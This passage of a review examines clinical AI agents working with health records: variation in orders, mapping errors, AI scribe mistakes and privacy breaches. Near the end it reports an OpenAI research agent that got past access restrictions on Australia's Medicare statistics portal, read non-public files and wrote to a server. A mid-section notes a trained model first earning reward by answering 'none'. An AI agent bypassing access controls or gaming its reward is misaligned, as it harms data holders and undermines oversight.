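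For each task, the researchers compared the orders from the five runs, including the address the agent sent them to. The table shows the number of tasks in which the orders differed between runs.

| | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Any difference between the orders | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
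| Order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different address | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different coded value, dose or analyte | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama at the higher temperature, identical runs produced different orders in all 43 tasks that led to an order. In 28 of these tasks, the clinical content differed. The code differed in 23 tasks, a recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3, and some tasks differed in more than one of these ways. In a magnesium task, for example, one run ordered a gram of magnesium, while another filed an observation, which would not have given the patient any.

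In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. Three of the runs filed it like this:

| LOINC code | Meaning of the code | Value filed |
|---|---|---|
| 8480-6 | Systolic (upper) pressure | 118/77 |
| 8462-4 | Diastolic (lower) pressure | 118 |
| 8462-4 | Diastolic (lower) pressure | 77 |

The last entry is correct but lacks the upper value. The middle entry records a normal reading as a diastolic pressure of 118, which would suggest severe high blood pressure. The agent has in effect created a mapping error, but only in some runs.

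Missing orders are also hard to notice. In the 26 tasks where only some runs placed an order, 72 runs placed none, and in 61 of those runs the agent reported that it had finished. Some of them may have been right, because placing no order can be correct in three of the five task types. Qwen placed no orders in the potassium runs, yet it passed 46% of them at the lower temperature and 40% at the higher one.

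The benchmark's verdicts hid much of the variation between runs. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict, nearly always a fail, although their orders differed. When a model passed a task in all five runs, its orders differed at most in a label, such as "orthopaedic" in one run and "orthopedic" in another. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from one run to the next. It is still unclear whether an agent that always passes might also vary the content of its orders.

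These rates do not carry over to frontier models. Both models tested are tiny by current standards, had been compressed to run on one consumer graphics card, and failed most of their runs. They also used the original set-up, in which agents write their own web requests. Many of the differences came from that step, which Chen and colleagues have since removed. Differences in clinical content appeared in only one of the four columns. When the researchers reran Qwen at the higher temperature with less compression, orders no longer went to different addresses, but the number of tasks with an order missing in some runs rose from 4 to 12. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of these differences. They chose small models because some hospitals cannot send patient data to an outside company and must run a model on their own hardware.

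The counts also depend on the number of runs. If each run has a 10% chance of departing from the usual order, at least one departure will occur in 41% of tasks with five runs and 65% of tasks with ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree, a rate that is easier to compare across studies. This rate was 78% for Llama at the higher temperature and 29% for Qwen.

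The closest evidence on how much frontier models' orders vary between runs comes from PhysicianBench, where GPT-5.5 solved 57% of tasks at least once and 28% every time. Liu and colleagues measured whether each run succeeded but did not compare the orders between runs, so an agent that failed a task three times might have placed the same wrong order each time or three different ones.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always make a model give the same reply to the same request. The two small models did so when they handled one request at a time, but a hospital's server would process requests from many users together, which slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues imitated this, 4 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings gave more than one reply in 20 attempts. The differences were in the text of short replies, and the researchers did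 not test whether they would affect an order.

### Correct codes in the wrong chart

An entry can have the right code and value but belong to another patient. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice this, using emergency department data from MIMIC-IV. The agent received ten visit records from one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. If it was unsure, it could enter "UNKNOWN". The researchers altered one of the ten visits by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the age.

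The six models made 1.2 million tool calls and mostly copied the codes despite the changes. GPT-4.1 flagged a swapped header in 17.4% of runs but none of the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swaps and fewer than 1% of the changed numbers and ages. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases.

These models are no longer current, and they were told to copy codes and were not explicitly asked to verify the patient. A tired clerk might also miss a one-digit difference, but a swapped header is a large discrepancy, and the agents had an easy way to express doubt. Ordinary software could also check whether the two record numbers match. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, recommends fixed checks of this kind before an agent starts work, warning that agents might otherwise apply a stroke protocol to the wrong patient or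 attribute a genetic result to the wrong family.

A check that compares patient numbers between systems requires somebody to know which numbers should match. If the laboratory and the EHR number patients differently and nobody has documented how the numbers correspond, a strict comparison will block correct entries, and staff may switch it off.

### Illustration: a valid order based on a wrong code

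The following case is invented. A hospital laboratory measures potassium in blood serum and, for some dialysis patients, in used dialysis fluid. Somebody has mapped both local codes to 2823-3, the LOINC code for serum or plasma. A patient with kidney failure has two results from the same morning:

```
Time    Local code   Sample           LOINC    Value
06:00   K-S          serum            2823-3   5.8 mmol/L
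09:00   K-DF         dialysis fluid   2823-3   3.0 mmol/L
```

In a hypothetical run of MedAgentBench's potassium task, an agent requests the patient's latest result under 2823-3, the LOINC code for blood potassium, and receives a low value of 3.0. Following the task's dosing rule, it orders 50 mEq of potassium and a blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. But the patient's potassium is actually too high, and their failing kidneys cannot remove the extra, so the dose could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

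The order is for the right patient, and a FHIR server would accept it. Five identical runs could well produce 50 mEq each time. A grader that calculated the expected dose by searching for code 2823-3 would also find 3.0 and pass the agent.

The agent could still have noticed the problem by requesting the last few results instead of only the latest, which would have shown potassium apparently falling from 5.8 to 3.0 in three hours. It could also have checked the diagnosis of kidney failure or, if the laboratory fills in that field, the sample type. Without such a check, it might write "low potassium, replaced" in the day's note, leaving the next reader with a false diagnosis.

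### AI-written notes as evidence for the next reader

Many hospitals and practices already use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and examined the 565 resulting notes. No real patients took part. The material included recorded consultations with actors and scenarios that the researchers wrote.

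AI models searched the notes and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of the notes). The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication, and the next largest, with 93, concerned invented names and sexes. Some findings describe the same error.

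| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | Allergy to aspirin |
| The patient gives his name as John Smith | "a 32-year-old woman" |
| The patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| The patient takes ibuprofen for cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| The practice still has to arrange an ECG, a heart tracing | An ECG done that day |
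| The clinician and patient speak by telephone | Findings from a physical examination |

Any of these errors could lead to a wrong order later, even if the next agent reads the record correctly. An agent that checks for allergies would withhold aspirin from a patient who may be having a heart attack. An agent that looks for a recent ECG would find one in the note and not order another. If an agent copied the aspirin allergy from the note into the coded allergy list, decision support would warn other doctors about it too.

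The scribes worked without a patient record, which in real use would often supply the name, sex and date. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. They also cite a scribe vendor's comparison of notes on the same encounters, in which 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes contained invented content.

The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as an error. The checking models confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones, and the share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples of the confirmed errors; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with them, so either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to accept any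 flagged error. The individual examples are therefore better evidence than the overall rate. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would correct before signing.

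## Tests of better documentation and AI-assisted mapping

Many of the errors described so far occurred because the agent lacked a fact, such as how a database formats diagnosis codes or which local code means potassium. A hospital could document these facts, train a model on its own data, or use AI to fill in the missing mappings. Researchers have tried all three, with the best results where someone already knew the right answer.

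### One sentence of guidance

In FHIR, a visit that is over has the status "finished". "Completed" is not a valid visit status, so an agent that searches for a patient's last "completed" visit will find nothing. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling the agent this helps.

Researchers at Oracle Health built the test from synthetic patients. The agent has to check a claim, for example that a patient received a vaccine during the last completed visit, and choose one of four labels. A record of the vaccination means "supported", a record marked "not done" means "refuted", both together mean "conflicting evidence", and no usable record means "insufficient evidence". For strict success, the agent must also cite exactly the right records and search completely.

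GPT-5.6 Luna did 3,600 tasks twice, once with and once without a statement that FHIR records completed visits as "finished". The statement raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%, but it also made the agent choose "insufficient evidence" less often in the 900 tasks where that was the right label.

| Tasks with insufficient evidence | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the visit | 661 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
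| Right label | 49.2% | 29.3% |
| Strict success | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Both results can be true because an agent that cannot find the visit tends to answer "insufficient evidence", which is correct in these 900 tasks even if the agent never saw the relevant records. An agent that finds the visit with the help of the guidance often misinterprets the records there, such as a test result marked "entered in error".

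In the 661 tasks where the agent found the visit both times, its choice of label hardly changed. The guidance therefore probably exposed mistakes that the failed searches had hidden, rather than making its judgement worse. A hospital that measured only how often its agent admitted to a lack of evidence would have concluded that the guidance made the agent's judgement worse.

The benefit varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra, tested on a separate group of patients, improved from 35.9% to 80.4%, while the changes for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

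Incomplete guidance can do harm. In another experiment, a short note explained which statuses make a test result usable, but left out the rules for cancelled, preliminary and conflicting results. With this note, Luna wrongly labelled a claim "supported" in 15 of 32 tasks where the evidence was insufficient, compared with 3 of 32 with an irrelevant note of the same length.

On edited records of 74 real patients, the complete set of rules raised strict success from about 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. Luna recognised insufficient evidence in all 148 cases, up from one. This is the best evidence in favour of documentation, but the researchers had written the rules themselves and knew that nothing was missing. A hospital can't be sure its documentation is complete, because some of its conventions may never have been written down.

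### Training compared with instructions

A general instruction to be careful helps much less. In EHR-RobustGym, the test with paired questions, Qiao and colleagues told agents to check their evidence before answering. They also trained smaller models on 2,000 questions, first using successful examples from stronger models. They then trained most of the smaller models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table lists success on supported and unsupported questions, with the best training method for each small model.

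| Model | Original | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% / 55.8% | 80.9% / 55.3% | not trained |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% / 26.3% | 68.1% / 32.3% | not trained |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% / 5.9% | 8.1% / 3.7% | 70.4% / 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2% / 0.0% | 1.2% / 0.0% | 47.4% / 35.8% |

After training, Qwen3-14B handled unsupported questions better than the far larger GPT-5.4. Part of the gain probably came from learning basic tool use, since the small models scored close to zero before training. The same model graded both the practice and the final test, so the trained models may have partly learned to give answers that it scores highly.

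The mix of training questions affects which questions a model handles well. Qwen3-8B, trained only on supported questions (those with answers), almost never handled unsupported ones correctly, and training it only on unsupported questions had the opposite effect. One method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on unsupported questions from 31.8% to 45.2% but cut its score on supported ones from 52.5% to 25.3%. Training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a test of school arithmetic from 78.9% to 33.7%, which would be worrying in an agent that calculates doses.

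In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on FHIR-AgentBench. The best agent in the benchmark's original study had answered half the questions correctly. Their model could fetch records and write code to examine them. It made eight attempts at each practice question, and a second model marked the answers. Its score on 424 validation questions rose from 19.7% to 77%.

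The model first learned to answer that no record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. A program that always replied "none" would score 26%, because 110 of the 424 validation questions have an empty or negative answer. The model later learned to find data, but it still often failed to follow the link from a prescription to the drug's name.

Training also made the model more consistent. The untrained model solved 47% of the questions at least once in five attempts, far more than its average of 19.7%. The trained model solved 80% at least once and averaged 77%, so asking it again would rarely correct its remaining errors.

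Knorr and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning the conventions of one server, which held the records of 100 patients. They consider 77% well below what autonomous clinical use would require. Learned conventions may not carry over to other data or harder questions. Training in EHR-RobustGym raised Qwen3-14B's score on EHR-Complex only from 6.8% to 9.0%, even though both use the same hospital database. A hospital that wanted to train a model on its own system would also need correct answers to the practice questions, and might have to retrain the model when codes changed, which is harder than correcting a written note.

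### How AI-assisted mapping works

Better mappings would help every agent and every decision support rule, not just one trained model. Suppose a laboratory calls a test "Kalium i.S.", German shorthand for potassium in serum, and reports values around 4 mmol/L. Mapping tools differ, but a full process has five steps:

1. Cleaning: software translates the name and spells out abbreviations, which gives "potassium in serum".
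2. Candidate retrieval: the software turns the name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for standard codes whose names have similar numbers. It might find 2823-3 (potassium in serum or plasma, measured in moles), 22760-3 (the same, measured by mass) and a code for potassium in urine.
3. Ranking: a language model compares the candidates and picks the best.
4. Checking units and values: mmol/L rules out 22760-3, the code for mass, and values around 4 make urine unlikely, which leaves 2823-3.
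5. Human review: somebody who knows the laboratory accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion.

Ranking the retrieved codes can make mapping much more accurate. In *H-DDx* (2025), which mapped 101 diagnoses to ICD-10 codes, retrieval alone put the right code first in 71.3% of cases, and ranking by GPT-4o raised this to 93.1%. But ranking cannot recover a code that retrieval missed. *Transfer Learning for FHIR Questionnaire Terminology Binding* (2026) searched all 97,314 codes in its copy of LOINC for matches to 54 questionnaire items. The best method put the right code first for only 18.5% of the items, and no method had it among the first ten for more than 37%.

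Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, found that their mapping tool, LabBridge, was much less accurate when it had more codes to choose from. They used it to map 317 test names from a hospital in Guangdong and 288 from MIMIC-IV's emergency department data. With a list of 1,487 common codes, it mapped 81% to 90% of the names correctly, depending on the language model. With all 104,054 LOINC codes, the best model's accuracy fell from 90% to 41% on the Chinese names and 39% on the English ones. A short list is reasonable for routine tests, but it cannot contain the right code for every unusual test.

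LabBridge was less accurate on the most common Chinese tests (85%) than on the rarest in the sample (93%). Wu and colleagues explain that common tests such as potassium have many similar codes for serum, plasma and whole blood, while a hepatitis B antibody test is more distinctive. People find these distinctions hard too. The two graduate students who prepared the answer key agreed on only 63.4% of the codes, and a physician settled the rest.

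LabBridge's automatic check tests only whether a code exists, so it catches invented codes but misses real codes with the wrong meaning. When the translation step turned "mucus threads in urine" into "mucilaginous proteinuria", LabBridge chose the code for protein in urine, which passed the check because it is a real code.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) mapped local laboratory codes from the VA and counted a closely related LOINC code as correct. A related code may be good enough for grouping tests in research but not for an agent's exact search. *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline* (2026) excluded mappings that needed human judgement from its accuracy calculation, because several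 answers could be reasonable. In *Kineret* (2025), an Israeli hospital network reports accuracy above 90% for about 85% of its terms, and experts mapped the other 15% by hand.

Some of the best automated mapping results depend on mappings that people made earlier. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, mapped diagnoses and surgical procedures from four Korean hospital networks. The tool's first suggestion was right for 60% to 73% of terms. When it could also search mappings that experts had confirmed for the other networks, the range rose to 65% to 98%. The two networks with the highest scores probably shared record software, so most of their terms exactly matched already-mapped terms.

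The tool reduced the average time per term from 10 minutes to 2.4, which could make large mapping projects affordable. But it had no option to return no code, so it suggested one even when none was suitable. The researchers call human review indispensable. Reusing mappings makes that review more important, because a wrong mapping that reviewers miss at one hospital can become an exact match at the next.

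### Correcting codes from units and values

Correcting an existing mapping is often easier than making one from scratch. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson applied fixed rules, not a language model, to 6.34 billion cancer-care results. The rules draw on three hand-made tables of replacement codes, unit conversions and plausible ranges.

The software first checks whether the unit fits the code. If a platelet count is in femtolitres, a unit of volume, the software changes the code to the one for platelet volume. It then converts the unit, or fills it in if missing, as long as the result falls within the plausible range. For glucose by mass, the range is 40 to 400 mg/dL. A value of 0.12 g/dL becomes 120 mg/dL, but 120 g/dL would become 120,000 mg/dL, so the software treats the unit as a typing error and changes it to mg/dL, leaving the number at 120.

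After correction, the share of results with the expected unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. This measures agreement with the researchers' own table, since nobody could check billions of results with the original laboratories. The researchers also compared the corrected values with the distribution of values known to be right, which would reveal widespread errors but not a wrong unit for one unusual patient.

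The method cannot reliably distinguish blood samples from other fluids when both use similar units. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson intend it for research, not for decisions about a patient's care. The audit by McDonald and colleagues found 4.6% of results under the wrong code. Their own correction algorithm cut that share to 0.1%, according to *Knowledge Representation and Management*, a review of research from 2023.

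### A human programme in Taiwan

Before language models, Taiwan tried to improve mappings with training and expert advice. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* describes the programme, which ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered tests for 20 pathogens at 53 hospitals. Hospitals mapped their own tests or hired a contractor. A panel of LOINC specialists, laboratory experts and public health officials reviewed the mappings and answered the hospitals' questions. The panel met to discuss harder problems and referred those it could not solve to the LOINC committee.

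Mapping coverage improved by 26.5% at hospitals that joined in 2014, compared with 5.8% and 3.9% at those that joined in 2015 and 2016. The researchers attribute the larger improvement to the longer period of feedback, but there was no comparison group. Because these figures measure coverage rather than accuracy, the 26.5% is not comparable with LabBridge's 90%. By late 2016, coverage was 96.0% at the six hospitals with previous LOINC experience and 79.8% at the others. Contractors did no better than hospital staff.

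The panel could use information that was not in the data. For example, the laboratory system listed the specimen for a hepatitis B test as "blood", but the laboratory experts knew that staff separate the serum and test that. A model might guess this from general knowledge of the test, but somebody in the laboratory can confirm it. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (2026), which describes a project at German university hospitals, likewise concludes that only the local centres can code laboratory data adequately.

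### Conventions that leave no trace

A model can often work out what a code means from its name, unit and values. When a dialysis unit types "post" into the body-site field, that entry is a clue, and a capable agent might find others in notes or manuals. Better models will probably recover more of these meanings than today's mapping tools do.

Other conventions can't be inferred from the records. Suppose staff at one clinic enter "penicillin allergy" only after a confirmed reaction, while staff at another enter it whenever a patient mentions one. If two patients, one from each clinic, have otherwise identical records, even a very capable model has no basis for treating them differently. It can return the likelier interpretation or flag the uncertainty, but someone has to be asked to find out which meaning applies.

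A guess is most dangerous when it isn't marked as one. For example, a glucose result of 45 mg/dL is dangerously low, and the patient needs sugar. A result of 45 mmol/L equals about 810 mg/dL, which is dangerously high, and the patient may need insulin. If the unit is missing, software that fills in units by plausibility would choose mg/dL, because 45 is within the range of 40 to 400. That is nearly always right at a US hospital. But once "mg/dL" is in the record, a doctor or agent has no reason to question it, whereas a missing unit might prompt a call to the laboratory.

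If a tool with 90% accuracy maps 500 local tests, about 50 of the mappings will be wrong, and nothing will distinguish them from the other 450. If the tests stay unmapped, staff at least know which 500 need work. Unmapped tests are still a risk, because agents often report an empty search as "none". The record has to state that the meaning of each unmapped test is unknown.

Some developers already guard against mapping errors. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records, includes no diagnosis code based solely on a language model's output, and gives a laboratory finding a LOINC code only if a separate text search finds a match. Only 28.9% of the laboratory findings have a LOINC code, mostly because the others are descriptions that don't correspond to a single LOINC test. *EHR2Trace* (2026), a system for converting hospital data, keeps the original code and a link to its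 source for entries that have not yet been mapped. The cancer-care method records every change, the reason for it and the old value, so that users can undo the change.

A useful entry would combine these features and also list what nobody has established. For the dialysis fluid test in the invented potassium case, it might read:

```
Local code:      K-DF
Proposed code:   2823-3, potassium in serum or plasma
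Based on:        name, unit, range of values
Unknown:         specimen
Alternative:     potassium in dialysis fluid
Proposed by:     mapping tool, 12 May 2026
Confirmed by:    nobody yet
```

An agent that reads this entry could still fetch the result of 3.0, but it would have a reason to ask about the specimen before ordering potassium. Researchers need to test whether agents would act on such warnings. In PatientFlowSynth, agents followed complete rules almost perfectly but drew unsupported conclusions from an incomplete note. The entry would also help people, because a laboratory technician who saw that the specimen was unknown could probably record it within a minute.

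## Privacy incidents and surveys from health organisations using AI

Poor documentation can also lead to privacy breaches. Hospitals build some of their rules on who may see which data into the EHR, but only staff know the others, just as only staff know what many local codes mean. An AI agent can break one of these unwritten rules even if it signs in correctly and stays within its permissions.

### More data than the task needs

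Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient has had a potassium test this month. The agent could send either of these queries:

```
GET Observation?patient=S123&code=2823-3&date=ge2026-12-01
GET Observation?patient=S123
```

The first query returns the potassium results since 1 December. The second returns every observation in the record, which may include an HIV test, a pregnancy test and a drug screen. The first query is enough in a well-documented system, but in a poorly documented one the new potassium results may be under a local code, and fetching everything is a sensible way to find them.

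Many agents in the tests described earlier gave wrong answers because they searched too narrowly. The obvious remedy is a wider search, but that exposes more of the patient's record, so safety and privacy conflict. A catalogue of local codes would reduce this conflict, because an agent could look up the right code without opening any patient's data.

In the US, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main law on health data, has a "minimum necessary" standard. Hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more patient data than the purpose requires. To avoid delaying care, the standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives data for treatment. This exemption does not cover the use of data within a hospital, which must decide which groups of staff need which kinds of data and limit their access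 accordingly. The hospital may well decide that treating doctors need the whole record.

An agent that helps a doctor choose a dose will usually have a lot of freedom under this rule, and an agent that prepares insurance claims will have much less. A single task can serve both purposes, as when a doctor asks an agent to plan a heart scan and request the insurer's approval. The agent may have good reason to read the whole chart to plan the scan, but if it attaches the whole chart to the request, it discloses a note about past depression that has nothing to do with the scan. A code on the note could not determine whether the agent should use it, because that depends on which part of the task the agent is doing.

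The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar principle, data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. It has no general exemption for treatment, although treatment can justify reading a great deal. Ontario's health privacy law lets hospitals collect only what is reasonably necessary, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026). To comply with any of these rules, an agent needs to know what its task requires, which clinicians rarely specify in a request.

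### Restrictions that were never coded

FHIR has a place for privacy restrictions, the security label. HL7's codes for it include N for normal, R for restricted and V for very restricted, and further labels can give the reason, such as HIV or substance use. A labelled note looks like this in simplified form:

```
DocumentReference
  patient:         S123
  type:            progress note
  security label:  R (restricted)
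```

The label that marks a note as confidential is optional. Without it, a teenager's confidential note looks like any other progress note to an agent preparing a summary for the parents. A missing label can mean either that somebody judged the note harmless or that nobody reviewed it.

Gaps in labelling are easy to overlook. If a clinic has 10,000 notes, 400 of them sensitive, and staff have labelled only 300 of the 400, an agent that relies on the labels will treat the other 100 as ordinary. Those 100 are spread among 9,700 unlabelled notes, so a privacy officer who reads 50 unlabelled notes at random has about a 60% chance of finding no sensitive ones.

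Software can add labels automatically, for example by comparing the codes in a record with value sets of sensitive diagnoses, tests and drugs. This method depends on the quality of the codes, so an HIV test with an unmapped local code gets no label.

Labelling one record as restricted also does not protect the same information in other records. A clinic might restrict a note about opioid addiction but leave buprenorphine, a common treatment for it, on the medication list. It might restrict the note from a teenager's visit but not the appointment, prescription or bill. An experienced receptionist checks all of these before printing anything for a parent, but may never have written this practice down.

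Agents can create new gaps in labelling when they write documents. If an agent reads a restricted note and mentions its contents in a discharge letter, the letter will lack the note's restriction label unless the surrounding software copies it over. Another agent may later open only the letter and have no indication that the information is restricted.

### Data sent to the wrong people

In Ontario in 2024, an AI note-taker emailed details of seven hospital patients to a list of 65 people. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

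A doctor who left the hospital in June 2023 was still on the invitation for its online hepatology rounds, where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. He had joined with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool that can read a user's calendar and join meetings. On 23 September the tool joined the rounds without notice and recorded them. It then sent an email with a summary and access to the transcript, which included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

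Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the former doctor's AI agent attended these rounds without him. The agent was much simpler than those in the tests described earlier, since it only joined, transcribed and emailed. The breach still depended on a gap between what people knew and what the system recorded. The doctor's former colleagues knew he had left, but the invitation still listed him.

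The hospital learned of the recording from an email the tool sent. The hospital asked everyone on the list to delete the message, and 53 people confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital as well. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital ask Otter.ai directly.

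One of the hospital's remedies was a firewall that blocks such tools on its premises. This probably would not have stopped a tool that joined through the personal account of someone who no longer worked there. The commissioner's office recommended an online lobby where the host has to admit each participant. This would have had a better chance of stopping the tool, because the host knows who belongs in the meeting even if the invitation is out of date.

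The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario also reviewed incidents involving ordinary software at the Algonquin Family Health Team. The team's record system broadcast messages containing patient data to everyone on a shared system, including users not authorised to see it.

An agent inside an EHR could make a similar mistake with a single field. Suppose a hospital's front desk uses the "primary doctor" field for whichever doctor made the last referral. An agent asked to send a psychiatric report to the patient's GP would then send it to, say, a foot surgeon. The address is valid and the recipient is a doctor, so an automatic check would probably let the message through. Filing data in the wrong chart has the same effect, because anyone entitled to read that chart can then read about another patient.

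### Uploads to outside AI tools

Several US health organisations reported in 2026 that patient data had gone into outside AI tools. The largest of these incidents was at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, which alerted 3,182 patients in October after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*; Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*).

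An unsigned local news item, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), describes the spreadsheet, which covered admissions and treatment between May and September. The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review. The table compares this upload with three others. The details for Lake Burien, a mental health facility in Washington State, and Weill Cornell Medicine in New York come from 葉 (2026), *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, a Taiwanese news report based on The HIPAA Journal. Loma Linda University Health (2026) published its own notice.

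| Organisation | Patient names | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | Yes | Record and account numbers, treatment dates, departments, drugs given, names of clinicians |
| Lake Burien | Yes | Diagnoses, drugs |
| Loma Linda | Not listed | Record number, date of birth, some orthopaedic details |
| Weill Cornell | No | Record and examination numbers, dates and times, facilities, names of clinicians, clinical details |

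The Lake Burien employee used a personal ChatGPT account more than once for help drafting case summaries. The facility informed the families of 12 patients. A similar incident at Western State Hospital affected four more patients. The Loma Linda upload happened during a research study that an ethics board had approved.

Once data has left a hospital's systems, the hospital depends on others to delete it. Johns Hopkins told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data. The employee can show that the conversation is no longer in the account's history, but the hospital has no simple way to check the company's servers or backups.

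These were apparently mistakes by people, so they don't show how often agents send data to outside services. An agent could, however, do the same without anyone deciding to. For example, the description of a tool called "translate" might say that it translates text but not that it sends the text to another company. If a doctor asked an agent for a Spanish discharge letter, using the tool would disclose patient data, and neither the doctor nor the agent would have any indication of this. The missing documentation here is about the tool, not the patient record, and the hospital could supply it by listing where each tool sends data and which data it may receive.

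### Details that identify people in combination

Weill Cornell treated the upload as a privacy incident even though it contained no patient names, contact details or Social Security numbers. Anyone with access to the medical centre's record system could look up a patient by record number, and someone without access might still recognise a patient from several details together.

For example, suppose a radiology department examines 20 patients an hour and one examination in 20 is a knee scan. The department then does one knee scan an hour on average. Someone who knows that a colleague had a knee scan on Tuesday at ten could find the row and read the colleague's diagnoses, past operations and drugs. No single detail used in the search would identify anyone on its own.

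Removing identifying details is harder when nobody has documented the columns. A program that prepares data for research typically deletes a list of fields, such as name, address and record number. If a laboratory stores the record number in a local field called "REF2" that is not on the list, the number stays in the file. The program can also miss names in free text, such as "wife of Dr Shaw", because they are not in a name field.

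An agent can also reveal patients' identities by combining details that were harmless when kept apart. A researcher who asks for the ages, postcodes and diagnoses of patients with a rare disease may get a table in which each row describes one recognisable person. Agents in EHR-RobustGym often failed to apply a rule against reporting on very small groups, even though it was in their instructions. An agent would not have that instruction in a hospital where the rule is only an unwritten habit of the research office.

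### An agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The incident that received the most attention in 2026 occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance. The site is not a hospital record system. It holds non-sensitive statistics, including spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

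OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to study public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents that the government tabled in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got past the access restrictions on the Medicare portal.

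In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access.

Government officials gave a similar account, saying that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server (AI Incident Database, *Services Australia*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider intrusion into the agency's network (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Investigations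 were still under way at the time.

That distinction matters because Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people through Medicare, welfare payments and child support, according to the national auditor, ANAO. A headline about a hacked "Medicare" system could easily suggest that the agent had reached those records.

The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the email to a general address for security tips, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September. Albanese called the incident unacceptable and criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had reported it.

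In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company discovered two of them, which it classed as "critical", only months after they happened.

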